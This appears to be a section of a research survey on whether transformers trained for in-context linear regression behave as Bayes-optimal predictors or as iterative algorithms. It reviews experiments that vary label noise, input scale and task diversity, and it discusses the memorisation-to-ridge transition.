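How well a manipulation separates two predictors depends on the pair. The entries below assume standard Gaussian inputs, an isotropic Gaussian prior and noisy training labels, except where a row changes one of these. If the training labels have no noise, the Bayes-optimal predictor in the first and third rows is identical to OLS, so it differs clearly from gradient descent that stops early.

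| Manipulation | Bayes-optimal predictor and OLS | Bayes-optimal predictor and k-step gradient descent | Bayes-optimal predictor and preconditioned gradient descent | Gradient descent and Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More label noise than in training | Clear | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Contexts longer than in training | Fades with length | Clear if the steps are fixed | Clear if the steps are fixed | Clear if Newton takes α from the prompt |
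| Very unequal eigenvalues of XᵀX | Clear | Moderate | Moderate | Clear |
| Query orthogonal to the examples | None | None | None | None |
| Orthogonal query, correlated inputs | None | None | Clear if the matrix comes from the input covariance | None |
| Orthogonal query, correlated prior | Clear | Clear | Weak if the matrix is the prior covariance | None |
| Few training tasks | Clear | Clear | Clear | None |
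| Check for linearity in the query | None | None | None | None |
| Query along the difference of the weight vectors | Squared gap × d | Squared gap × d | Squared gap × d | Squared gap × d |

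## Agreement on the training distribution, and what changed noise and scale add

The most direct experiment is to train a network on one distribution, draw fresh prompts from the same distribution, and measure how far the network's predictions are from each candidate's. Any procedure that is nearly Bayes-optimal on that distribution will pass, so the test mostly rules out poor candidates. Changing the label noise or the scale of the data after training makes the test stricter.

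### Two measures of agreement

Besides the squared prediction difference, Akyürek and colleagues used the implicit linear weight difference, which is the mean squared distance between two predictors' implied weight vectors. For standard Gaussian queries, the two measures are equal when both predictors are linear in the query, so the weight difference adds information only if the network's answers are partly nonlinear.

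The main network had 16 layers, 4 heads and a hidden size of 512, the combination with the lowest validation loss in a search over sizes. It trained for 500,000 steps on prompts of 40 noiseless pairs with d = 8. For almost any number of examples, it was within 0.01 of OLS on both measures. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those of the minimum-norm one.

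OLS fitted better than the other candidates in this comparison, which were weak: three-nearest-neighbour averages, ridge regression with λ = 0.1, a single step of gradient descent on the whole context, and a single pass of online gradient descent. The comparison did not include gradient descent run to convergence from zero, which would have fitted as well as OLS because it reaches the same minimum-norm solution. The noiseless match therefore rules out a single gradient step but not many steps.

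### Five noise ratios, five networks

With noisy labels, the Bayes-optimal predictor is no longer OLS, so Akyürek and colleagues repeated the comparison at five values of σ²/τ². The table gives the squared prediction difference between the network and each least-squares candidate, divided by d, averaged over contexts with too few examples to determine w, and multiplied by 100,000.

| Candidate | σ²/τ² = 0 | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
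|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | **1.25** | 13.4 | 39.6 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/16 | 11.0 | **3.29** | 11.2 | 82.4 | 292 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/9 | 34.9 | 9.65 | **3.86** | 45.0 | 215 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/4 | 169 | 86.4 | 43.9 | **3.30** | 68.1 |
| Ridge, λ = 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75.2 | **6.10** |

Ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty is the best candidate in every column. At the highest ratio, OLS is 68 times as far from the network as ridge is. Three columns use the same noise, σ = 0.5, with prior standard deviations of 1.5, 1 and 0.75, so the width of the prior affects the network's shrinkage even when the noise is fixed.

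But each column is a different network, trained on its own noise and prior. Training could have fitted the constants of an iterative procedure to each ratio as easily as it could have produced a posterior formula. Gradient descent on the penalised loss and Newton's iteration on XᵀX + λI both reach the values on the diagonal if the trained weights contain the right λ. The grid rules out plain OLS for the four noisy networks and strongly supports claim (a), that the outputs are Bayes-optimal on the training distribution. It cannot show that any network would change its penalty if the noise changed.

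The small distances on the diagonal are some evidence against the simplest iterative alternative, gradient descent on the *unpenalised* error with one stopping time per network. In the last column, the distance of 6.10 corresponds to filter factors that differ from the ridge ones by roughly 0.015 or less on average, if the network shrinks each direction separately. With λ = 4/9, ridge regression keeps 0.947 of the OLS coefficient at eigenvalue 8 and 0.643 at eigenvalue 0.8. Gradient flow stopped early enough to match ridge at eigenvalue 8 keeps only 0.255 at eigenvalue 0.8. If it instead matches ridge at eigenvalue 0.8, it keeps essentially all of the coefficient at eigenvalue 8, an error of 0.053. Both eigenvalues are common in these contexts, so this form of early stopping probably fits worse than ridge regression, even with the stopping time retuned for each network. This objection does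 not apply to more flexible procedures such as GD++.

Ridge regression is the exact benchmark here because every training prompt has a fresh weight vector. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that if training reuses M fixed vectors, ridge regression is only approximately optimal, even when M is large. The approximation is worst after only a few examples in the prompt, which is where Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement.

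The match also depends on network size. In the same study, shallower networks came closer to other candidates, even on noiseless data.

### Measuring the gap to the exact Bayesian prediction

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, compared a GPT-2-style network that has no positional embeddings with a Bayesian predictor that is not a single ridge regression. They measured the Bayes gap, which is the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and the posterior mean.

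Each prompt came with equal probability from one of two families of five-dimensional regression tasks. The label is linear in the inputs in the first family and linear in the hyperbolic tangent of each input in the second. Each weight had variance 1, with mean 3 in the first family and −3 in the second, and the noise level was σ = 0.1. The Bayesian predictor computes the probability of each family given the examples and uses these probabilities to weight the average of the two posterior means.

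After training on 12.8 million prompts of 15 examples, the network had a Bayes gap below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts. This is close agreement, since the labels in the linear family have a variance of about 50. This agreement also rules out OLS and ridge regression towards zero as descriptions of the network in short contexts, because neither uses the two prior means.

The same figure rules out much less in longer contexts. Once 15 examples have identified the linear family, the posterior mean and OLS differ by only about 0.00001 in mean square, because λ is 0.01. A gap of up to 0.01 could be about a thousand times larger than that difference, so it cannot show which of the two the model matches.

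Wakayama and Suzuki studied how the gap shrinks in smaller training runs, varying the number of training prompts N from 128 to 8,192 and the prompt length p from 1 to 15. A curve with terms in pN and 1/N explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while curves in N alone or p alone explained 3% or less. This fits their theorem, which bounds the gap for a simplified transformer that averages over its examples with equal weights. The theorem supports claim (a), that enough training on enough prompts brings the outputs close to the posterior mean. However, a network could meet the bound with any sufficiently accurate internal procedure.

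A harder experiment used three families and noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With five examples, the network's mean squared errors were 0.156, 0.282 and 0.338, compared with 0.109, 0.224 and 0.317 for the exact Bayesian predictor. Both predictors' errors rose with noise, but at the lowest noise level the network's error was 43% higher than the Bayesian one. The experiment compares problems of different difficulty and does not isolate how a network responds to noise levels absent from training. The theorem on distribution shift does not cover that case either, because it allows the inputs to change but holds the noise and tasks fixed.

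### Noise added after training

Garg and colleagues took a network they had trained on noiseless labels in 20 dimensions and added noise of variance 1 to the labels in its context. A predictor that adapted to the noise would shrink its estimates. The network's error instead stayed close to that of OLS except near 20 examples, where both errors peaked.

The peak occurs because OLS divides by the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Near n = d, some eigenvalues are close to zero, and the division magnifies the noise along those directions. With more examples, all the eigenvalues grow and the error falls again. Statisticians call this shape double descent. For this set-up, the expected errors of OLS and of ridge regression with the penalty suited to the noise are roughly as follows, as fractions of the error from always predicting zero:

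| Examples n | OLS | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 20 | no finite mean | 0.20 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two curves are almost the same at 10 and 40 examples, so only the region around 20 helps tell them apart. The network's peak there rules out predictors that infer the noise level from the prompt and predictors with a substantial fixed penalty.

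It also counts against plain gradient descent with one step per layer. After k steps of size η, with ηs at most 1, the filter factor is at most 1 and at most kηs, so each unit of noise variance adds at most kη along any direction. With 20 examples, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is typically about 80. Over twelve steps of size 1/80, noise would therefore add at most 0.15 to the normalised error, which is too little to produce much of a peak, so the network must come much closer to inverting XᵀX than these steps do.

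The fall in error after the peak also rules out the shortcut described earlier, which solves for w from the first 20 pairs and ignores the rest. Its error would stay at the n = 20 level no matter how many examples followed.

These results do not separate the Bayesian account from a procedure that runs to convergence, since both give OLS after noiseless training. Garg and colleagues remark that a network trained without noise could not be expected to learn the right regularisation. We would expect the peak if claim (b) held and the network applied the training prior's posterior formula to every prompt.

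### Training on several noise levels

A network can learn to infer the noise only if the noise varies during training. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-style networks on 20-dimensional problems with noise σ = 0.1 in some prompts and σ = 0.5 in others. The prior variance was 1/20 per coordinate, so the Bayes-optimal ridge penalties are 0.2 and 5. One network came close to the Bayes-optimal error at both noise levels, at every context length. With 20 examples, it did better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty.

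This result rules out more than fixed-penalty ridge regression. For given inputs, the average error of any estimator that is linear in the labels depends on the noise only through its mean variance. The best such estimator is ridge regression with λ equal to that mean variance divided by τ², even if the averages weight the two noise levels unequally. So no estimator that is linear in the labels can lie below the trade-off curve that ridge regression traces as λ varies. A network below that curve must respond nonlinearly to the labels, which k-step gradient descent, preconditioned gradient descent and Newton's iteration with fixed constants cannot do.

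The network therefore uses information about the noise from the prompt, but it is less clear whether it does so in a Bayesian way. Bai and colleagues prove that, instead of averaging over noise levels, a transformer can get close to the Bayes-optimal error by fitting ridge regression with several penalties to some of the examples, checking each fit on the rest, and keeping the best. Comparing errors alone would hardly distinguish the two methods. Reordering the examples, however, can change which penalty is chosen, while the Bayes-optimal average over noise levels stays the same.

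Vladymyrov and colleagues studied the same problem in networks of one to seven linear attention layers, with 20 examples in 10 dimensions. Each prompt had its own noise level, drawn either uniformly between 0 and a maximum or from a short list such as {1, 3}. They measured how much each network's error exceeded that of an oracle, ridge regression given the true noise level.

GD++ learned only a single noise level because it is linear in the labels. By the argument about linear estimators, training could not bring its average error below that of ridge regression with a single tuned penalty, which it roughly matched. The less restricted networks did better. When the maximum noise level was 4 or more, those with four layers beat a ridge regression that estimates the noise from OLS residuals. Those with five or more layers matched or beat a version of this estimator with two extra tuned constants.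 Two-layer networks still behaved as if the noise had one intermediate value.

Besides the label rescaling described earlier, the analysis showed how these networks can adapt their step size. One layer can add to each input a term proportional to that example's residual from the OLS fit. The next layer then multiplies the gradient step by roughly 1 + ωΣrᵢ², where rᵢ is the residual of example i and ω is a learned constant. If ω is negative, noisier prompts get smaller steps, which has the same effect as stopping earlier.

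The oracle is a slightly unfair benchmark, because a Bayesian predictor also has to infer the noise level. For noise levels of 1 and 3, error above the oracle is nearly the same as error above the Bayes-optimal predictor. Twenty examples in ten dimensions leave ten degrees of freedom in the residuals, and inferring the level from their sum of squares alone gives the wrong answer in only about 1% of prompts. With a continuous range of levels, the two errors can differ more, and matching a tuned ridge estimator does not show how close a network is to the posterior mean.

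Among the networks trained on noise levels {1, 3}, those with unrestricted weight matrices had lower error than those with diagonal matrices at the training levels, but higher error at levels absent from training. Both kinds trained on the same distribution, so the data alone did not determine how they would handle new noise levels.

Better extrapolation is not evidence of Bayesian inference here. Under a prior that allows only σ = 1 and σ = 3, with τ = 1, the posterior formula averages the ridge solutions for λ = 1 and λ = 9. On a prompt with σ = 5, its average would move to the λ = 9 solution, which shrinks too little. A network that shrank as much as σ = 5 requires would predict better than that formula, which would contradict claim (b). Measuring the implied ridge penalty at each test noise level would show this more directly than an error curve.

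### Trained at one noise level, tested at another

Bai and colleagues also trained separate networks at noise levels σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 and tested each at both. Each network was nearly optimal at the level it was trained on and suboptimal at the other. Any procedure with fixed constants would show this pattern, so the size of the drop in performance matters more than the fact that it occurs.

Claim (b) predicts that size. With 20 examples, a network that kept a penalty of 0.2 from low-noise training would have an error of about 1.18 on the noisier prompts, where the optimum is 0.39 and always predicting zero gives 1. A network that kept a penalty of 5 would have an error of about 0.25 on the cleaner prompts, where the optimum is 0.10. (These figures leave out the noise on the query's own label.) If the measured errors matched both predictions, they would show that each network keeps its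 training penalty under unfamiliar noise, but not whether the penalty comes from a posterior formula or an iterative procedure.

Demir and Doğan analysed a single attention layer that they trained at noise level σ = 0.1 and tested at other levels. The layer approximates softmax attention but keeps its temperature, which divides the attention scores and so controls how strongly the layer distinguishes between examples. They derived the layer's error for any combination of test inputs, tasks and noise, and the temperature that minimises that error.

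For inputs and weights with standard Gaussian distributions, the layer's prediction amounts to a constant a times the average of yᵢxᵢᵀx over the examples. The best constant for n examples is approximately

a = 1 / (1 + (d + σ²)/n).

With more noise, the best constant is smaller and the temperature must therefore be higher. The layer does not make this adjustment by itself, so the experimenter has to set the new temperature. But the best constant depends on the noise only through the sum d + σ², and in 50 dimensions d dominates unless the noise is very strong. With 100 examples, raising σ from 0.1 to 5 lowers the best constant from 0.67 to 0.57, and keeping the old one increases the error by only about 4%. Changed noise is a weak test for a predictor this crude, because the layer already loses so much accuracy by not inverting XᵀX that the wrong amount of shrinkage hardly matters.

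The same kind of test exists for nonlinear regression. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) measures the ratio of a transformer's error to that of kernel ridge regression, layer by layer, at several test noise levels and for three input distributions. Kernel ridge regression replaces the products of inputs in ordinary ridge regression with a similarity function, here a Gaussian one. A ratio near 1 suggests a fixed procedure if the benchmark's penalty stays at its training value, but adaptation if the penalty is adjusted to the test noise.

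### Rescaled labels and inputs

Scale is a separate test because the main candidates all behave the same way under it. Procedures with fixed constants scale their predictions exactly with the labels, and so does the posterior mean when the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero and the noise level is known. A network that fails this test therefore matches none of them.

With noiseless data, multiplying the true weight vector by a constant does the same to every label. Garg and colleagues tried this on their noiselessly trained network, and separately rescaled all the inputs, including the query. These are the errors with 40 examples, where OLS has none:

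| Factor | Weights rescaled | Inputs rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

The squared error in the middle column is lowest at the training scale and rises on both sides. The rise is small between 1/2 and 2, so the network is close to scaling correctly over that range. If the network's predictions scaled exactly with its labels, the squared error would grow with the square of the factor, or stay constant if measured relative to the variance of the labels.

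Rescaling the inputs increases the error much more, about 70-fold when they are doubled. Doubling the inputs also doubles the labels and the query, but neither seems to be the main cause. Doubling the labels alone brings the error only to 0.0016, and in a separate test the error changed little when the query alone was scaled up by a factor of up to 2 or down by up to 16. The remaining candidate is the scale of the example inputs, since doubling it multiplies every eigenvalue of XᵀX by four.

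Gradient descent with fixed step sizes would also do poorly here. If inputs shrink to a third of their usual size, the eigenvalues fall to a ninth, and the same steps no longer converge. If inputs triple in size, a step size suited to the training data makes the iteration diverge. Neither change affects OLS, or Newton's iteration if it computes its starting constant from the prompt. The failure on both smaller and larger inputs therefore looks like that of an iteration with constants fixed in training.

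But a network that had only fitted the right function over the usual range of inputs would also fail in both directions, and two further observations favour this explanation. First, Garg and colleagues trained three networks for each problem size, differing only in their random seeds. The networks' errors on ordinary prompts were nearly the same, but their errors on rescaled inputs varied widely, even in 10 dimensions. If training reliably produced one particular algorithm, its behaviour at new scales should depend less on the seed. Second, larger networks showed no clear improvement on rescaled inputs, although they did improve on several other unfamiliar prompts.

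Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher version of the label test in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions and fixed the largest singular value of X and its ratio to the smallest at 5. For the test, they drew larger weight vectors but left the input distribution unchanged, so the eigenvalues, and with them the convergence rate of gradient descent, stayed the same as in training.

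When the scale increased tenfold, the transformer's mean squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, a million times the 100-fold increase that exact scaling would have produced. The error of gradient descent with a fixed number of steps stayed at the same order of magnitude. The transformer's error could grow by such a large factor only because it was tiny on familiar problems, though still far above the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

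Liu and colleagues trace the problem to multiplication, which all these algorithms need. They prove that a single layer of softmax attention cannot exactly square its inputs, and in their experiments transformers learned to multiply only approximately. They also trained a different architecture, built entirely from polynomial operations, to perform individual gradient descent steps, and then applied it repeatedly. Under the same rescaling, its error grew 10,000 times less than the transformer's. This shows that a trained network can come much closer to passing the test when it carries out the algorithm's steps.

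Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms. Their evidence counts equally against claim (b), since the posterior mean for their noiseless training distribution is OLS, which scales perfectly. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker form of claim (c), in which the network carries out a procedure with approximate multiplications that are accurate only over the range of values seen in training. Testing that form requires keeping the inputs and labels within that range and changing something else.

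## Changed priors: training on few tasks or many

Changing the noise or scale after training does not change the training prior, but an experimenter can change it by drawing the weight vectors for all training prompts from a fixed list. No least-squares procedure can reproduce the Bayes-optimal predictor for such a list.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew M weight vectors from N(0, I) before training. M is the task diversity. For each training prompt, they picked one of these vectors at random and generated new inputs and noise. Most of their experiments used d = 8, noise variance σ² = 0.25 and prompts of 16 pairs.

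The memorising predictor is the posterior mean under this prior. It averages the listed vectors, weighting each wⱼ in proportion to exp(−‖y − Xwⱼ‖²/2σ²). The generalising predictor is the posterior mean under the Gaussian from which the listed vectors were drawn, and it is equivalent to ridge regression with λ = σ².

Raventós and colleagues then tested their networks on prompts generated from weight vectors outside the list. Because the label noise is Gaussian, the memorising predictor still makes a prediction on these prompts, but usually a poor one.

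### An example with two training tasks

In an example with d = 2 and σ² = 0.25, the list has two vectors, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). The context has two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so XᵀX is the identity and ridge regression multiplies each label by 1/1.25 = 0.8.

If the labels are 1 and 0, w₁ fits them exactly and w₂ has a squared error of 2. The ratio of w₂'s weight to w₁'s is then exp(−2/0.5) = e⁻⁴, so the memorising predictor puts 98% of the weight on w₁. If the labels are −1 and −1, as the new task (−1, −1) would produce without noise, both vectors have a squared error of 5 and each gets half the weight.

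| True weights | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate | Query | True label | Memorising prediction | Generalising prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), on the list | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.8, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| (−1, −1), new | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.8, −0.8) | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 | −1.6 |

The memorising predictor is better on the listed task but gets the sign wrong on the new task. More examples would not help, because its estimate always lies on the line segment between w₁ and w₂, and every point on that segment gives a prediction of 1 for the query (1, 1). With more examples, ridge regression would approach −2.

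### The diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained their main network, which had 8 layers and 128-dimensional embeddings, on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 vectors in the training list, the network's error closely tracked that of the memorising predictor, and it did badly on new tasks. With longer lists, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks but worse on the tasks it had trained on.

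This drift could mean that the network had not trained long enough to learn a long list. To check, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of training prompts by increasing the batch size. More training moved the network's predictions further from ridge regression for lists of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ vectors, as one would expect, but closer to it for lists of 2¹⁵ or more. They therefore put the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold.

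At 2¹⁵ training tasks, the network had seen each vector about 3,900 times in the shortest of these runs. The memorising predictor was still clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the two benchmarks could still be told apart. A further check used new tasks halfway between pairs of listed vectors, rescaled to a typical length. On these, the network followed the memorising predictor with 2⁵ training tasks, fell between the two benchmarks with 2¹⁰, and matched ridge regression with 2¹⁵.

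The threshold depends on the set-up:

- **Dimension.** It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, with the signal-to-noise ratio fixed and a larger network. This growth is about linear, although the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially.
- **Weight decay.** Stronger weight decay, which penalises large network weights, lowered it. The networks past the threshold then matched ridge regression less closely.
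- **Network size.** A network with 4 layers and 64-dimensional embeddings had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Making this small network wider or deeper raised it, but widening the main network had no visible effect.
- **Shape of the prior.** With weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵.

The main network has about eight times as many parameters as the small one, going by depth and width, and its threshold is also about eight times as high. That fits a simple limit on memory, but widening the main network did not raise its threshold, which counts against this explanation. In the Laplace experiment, more training again reduced the error on new tasks when the list was longer than the threshold. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the optimal predictor for whichever distribution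 produced the list. If so, transformers do not simply default to ridge regression when a list is too long.

The number of tasks is only one kind of diversity. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) instead restricted the training tasks' weight vectors to a cap of a sphere, and found that networks generalised to tasks on the opposite side of the sphere once the cap's polar angle passed about 120°.

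These results show little about the procedure inside the network. The match at low diversity rules out the least-squares procedures, but a network could compute the memorising average in many ways. At high diversity, every procedure that ends near the ridge solution fits equally well. The design distinguishes between priors, and Raventós and colleagues say they did not study the mechanism.

### Ridge first, memorising later

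Testing only the finished network misses changes that happen during training. Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2 to 2²⁰ tasks and tracked the error on new tasks as training progressed. With up to 2³ tasks, the networks never generalised, and with 2⁴ to 2⁶ they generalised partially. With 2⁷ to 2¹¹ tasks, the error on new tasks first fell to that of ridge regression and then rose again, ending between the two benchmarks. With 2¹² tasks or more, it fell and stayed low. Panwar and colleagues call the rise "forgetting" and found more of it in higher dimensions.

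*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* calls the same pattern "transient ridge" and examines it in two-layer networks with 2.65 million parameters, again in eight dimensions but with σ² = 0.125. Each network trained for 150,000 steps. The step at which the error on new tasks was lowest came later for longer lists:

| Tasks M | Step with the lowest error on new tasks |
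|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |
| 724 | 39,900 |
| 1,024 | 145,300 |
| Unlimited | 150,000 (the end) |

By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks matched the memorising predictor, those trained on 362 or more matched ridge regression, and those trained on 182 and 256 were in between. This threshold is far below the 2¹⁴ of Raventós and colleagues, but the networks and the definitions differ. The threshold here depends on which predictor a network matches at the end of training, whereas theirs depends on which way a network moves with more training.

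The detour also appears on training tasks. All the lists in this study included the same task vector, so the researchers could compare every network's predictions on the same prompts from that task. As M grew towards the threshold, the networks' paths to the memorising predictor bent more and more towards ridge regression, so ridge regression is a stage in how these networks handle their own training tasks.

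The proposed explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, the evidence against a solution after n samples is approximately nL + c log n, where L is its average loss and c measures its complexity. Because the first term grows faster, a simple solution with a somewhat higher loss can be favoured when n is small but not when n is large. Estimates of c, based on how quickly the loss rises when the trained weights are perturbed, partly supported this explanation. The complexity of the memorising networks grew with M and exceeded that of the ridge-like networks from about the diversity where the detour first appeared. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate stopped growing, possibly because those networks only approximated the memorising predictor.

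The formula also predicts that ridge regression should eventually give way to the memorising predictor for any finite list, because the memorising predictor has the lower loss. Yet the networks above the threshold did not move away from ridge regression. The study lists four possible reasons without establishing which is correct: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of plasticity, and a real difference between gradient training and Bayesian inference. A related experiment with Markov chains (random sequences in which each symbol depends on the preceding ones) suggests that memorisation can also be partial. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks trained on more than about 2⁸ chains memorised only some of them, and a linear extrapolation suggested that they would memorise none at about 5,000 chains.

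### The dispute over "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour past the threshold non-Bayesian, which is correct in their sense of the term. The training prior is a list of M points, and the posterior mean under it is the memorising predictor. The networks do not match this predictor even on the training distribution, where their loss stays above the minimum. Claim (a), that the outputs are Bayes-optimal on the training distribution, is therefore false, and so is claim (b), that the network applies the posterior formula of its training prior everywhere.

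Other papers describe the same result in different terms. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) takes it to show that task diversity determines which prior the network follows, while *Learning Source Structure* (2026) takes it to show that the effective estimator changes with diversity. Under the first interpretation, a network past the task-diversity threshold is still Bayesian, but its prior is smoother than the one it was trained on.

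Raventós and colleagues tested one version of this idea by replacing every point on the list with a small Gaussian centred there, choosing the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. From 2¹³ tasks onwards, the network still did better than this smoothed predictor, so it is not just a memorising predictor smoothed in this way. But the test covers only one family of smooth priors. Widening the Gaussians while their centres stay in place makes the whole prior too wide, so no choice of width turns it into N(0, I). If the centres also shrank towards zero to keep the total variance at 1, the family would range from the memorising predictor to ridge regression, and some member of it might fit much better.

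Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, move the Bayesian inference from the prompt to the training run. They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight s on the memorising one. After N training steps,

log(s / (1 − s)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. Each predictor's complexity is estimated as the compressed size of the code and data it needs, raised to a power β. The memorising predictor has to store the whole list of M training tasks, so its penalty grows with M, while its advantage in loss shrinks. The penalty outweighs the loss advantage early in training but not later, so the model should use ridge regression first and memorise afterwards.

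The formula has only three parameters, α, β and γ, which were fitted across 11 training runs at a time. It predicted the outputs of regression networks with an average R² of 0.97. It also implies that the time before a network turns to memorising grows faster than linearly with M, and measurements in a simpler task, predicting draws from urns, agreed. In that task, wider networks memorised more, and the fitted complexity penalty was correspondingly lower.

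Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, and that it is approximately Bayesian given a bias towards simple solutions and slow learning from data. This is reasonable, but it changes the meaning of "Bayesian", because the prior is now a preference for short programs, which the experimenter did not choose and cannot read off the training data. A flexible enough penalty on complexity could make many departures from the training prior count as Bayesian, so the account's value depends on predictions such as the one about timing. The account is also known to fail at a constant learning rate, where networks stopped short of the memorising predictor that the formula requires them to reach. Lowering the rate during training sometimes fixed this, but in regression the fix worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

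### Observations that would separate the readings

Researchers disagree about what happens above the threshold if training continues. Raventós and colleagues hold that the network only gets closer to ridge regression. For their small network, the threshold did not move with eight times the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that the network approaches only ridge regression. In their regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, which still generalised after 100,000 steps, the predictions moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, and the distance to the memorising predictor shrank faster.

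Both observations can be right. Let p be how far the network has moved along the line from the generalising predictor to the memorising one, and e its remaining error at right angles to that line. The squared distance to ridge regression is p² + e². While e is still falling, this distance can shrink even though p is growing. The relative distance that Wurgaft and colleagues use does not have this problem, because for a network nearer to ridge regression a fall in e alone would not raise it. Measuring p directly would be better still:

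p (as a fraction of the line) = E[(f − G)(M − G)] / E[(M − G)²],

where f, G and M are here the predictions of the network, the generalising predictor and the memorising predictor on the same prompts. If p tends to zero in very long runs above the threshold, the network is settling on ridge regression. If p keeps rising, the threshold only marks where memorising becomes too slow to see.

The same reasoning weakens another piece of evidence for a sharp transition. In the small network of Raventós and colleagues, the training step at which predictions came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47 for up to 2¹⁰ tasks. With more tasks, it jumped to the end of training. The table above has a similar jump between 724 and 1,024 tasks. But the position of a curve's lowest point can jump even when the curve changes gradually, for example if an early dip becomes slightly shallower than a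 late one. In the runs of Raventós and colleagues, the falling learning rate probably reduced e towards the end, which would favour a late minimum.

A second observation would test whether a single smoother prior can describe a network whose predictions fall between those of the two predictors. Suppose this prior puts half its probability on the list and half on the Gaussian. A Bayesian predictor would recalculate that split for every prompt. In the two-task example, it gives the list a weight of 0.79 when the labels are 1 and 0, but only 0.0005 when they are −1 and −1. With the second pair of labels, it predicts −1.60 for the query (1, 1), almost the same as ridge regression. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues uses a weight that depends on training but not on the prompt, and with s = 0.5 it predicts −0.3. An experimenter could therefore estimate a half-trained network's weight separately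 on listed and new tasks and see whether it changes.

The forgetting results count against this kind of mixed prior for networks that have finished memorising. Even if the Gaussian had only 1% of the prior probability, the prediction in the example would be −1.48, so such a predictor would lose hardly any accuracy on new tasks. But in the two-layer networks with 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks rose to that of the memorising predictor. It is still unclear whether a fixed weight describes the intermediate networks, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to prompts from training tasks. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) proposes a different approach, predictive Monte Carlo, which would recover the prior from a network's own sampled continuations.

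### Priors with two components

Fixed lists make the prior discrete. Mixtures of continuous priors also give the Bayesian predictor a distinctive shape, without any need to memorise. Panwar and colleagues trained a network on noiseless problems in ten dimensions in which the first weight was 3 or −3 with equal probability and the other nine came from a standard Gaussian. After one example with input x and label y, the posterior mean of the first weight is

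3 tanh(3x₁y / s²), with s² = x₂² + … + x₁₀².

This is nonlinear in the label, so OLS and gradient descent with fixed constants cannot produce it. The network's implied weight vector was almost identical to the posterior mean of the mixture at every context length.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained networks on a mixture of two kinds of task, one a special case of the other. In half of the tasks, all d weights were Gaussian. In the other half, the last d/2 weights were zero. The labels had no noise, and d was 10 or 20. Given at least d/2 but fewer than d examples from a task of the second kind, the least-squares solution that uses all d inputs and the one that uses only the first d/2 both fit the examples perfectly, but they generally give different predictions for the query. The trained networks' predictions were much closer to those of the lower-dimensional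 solution.

A control experiment shows that this preference comes from the training tasks. A network trained only on tasks with d Gaussian weights followed the d-dimensional solution, even on prompts whose last d/2 weights were zero. The architecture therefore does not favour the simpler fit by itself. The training curriculum, which began with low-dimensional tasks, does not explain the result either, because a network trained without it reached the same solution, only more slowly. Panwar and colleagues found the same dependence on the prior with sums of sine and cosine waves. Their networks favoured low frequencies in short contexts only if low frequencies were more common in training, and favoured high frequencies when those were more common.

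Deora and colleagues explain the preference by comparing how probable the labels are under each component. Their calculation for d/2 < n < d compares densities over spaces of different dimension, but a shorter argument gives the same conclusion. With more than d/2 noiseless examples, a task with d Gaussian weights has probability zero of producing labels that the first d/2 input coordinates can fit exactly, so if the labels do fit, the posterior probability of the simpler component is 1.

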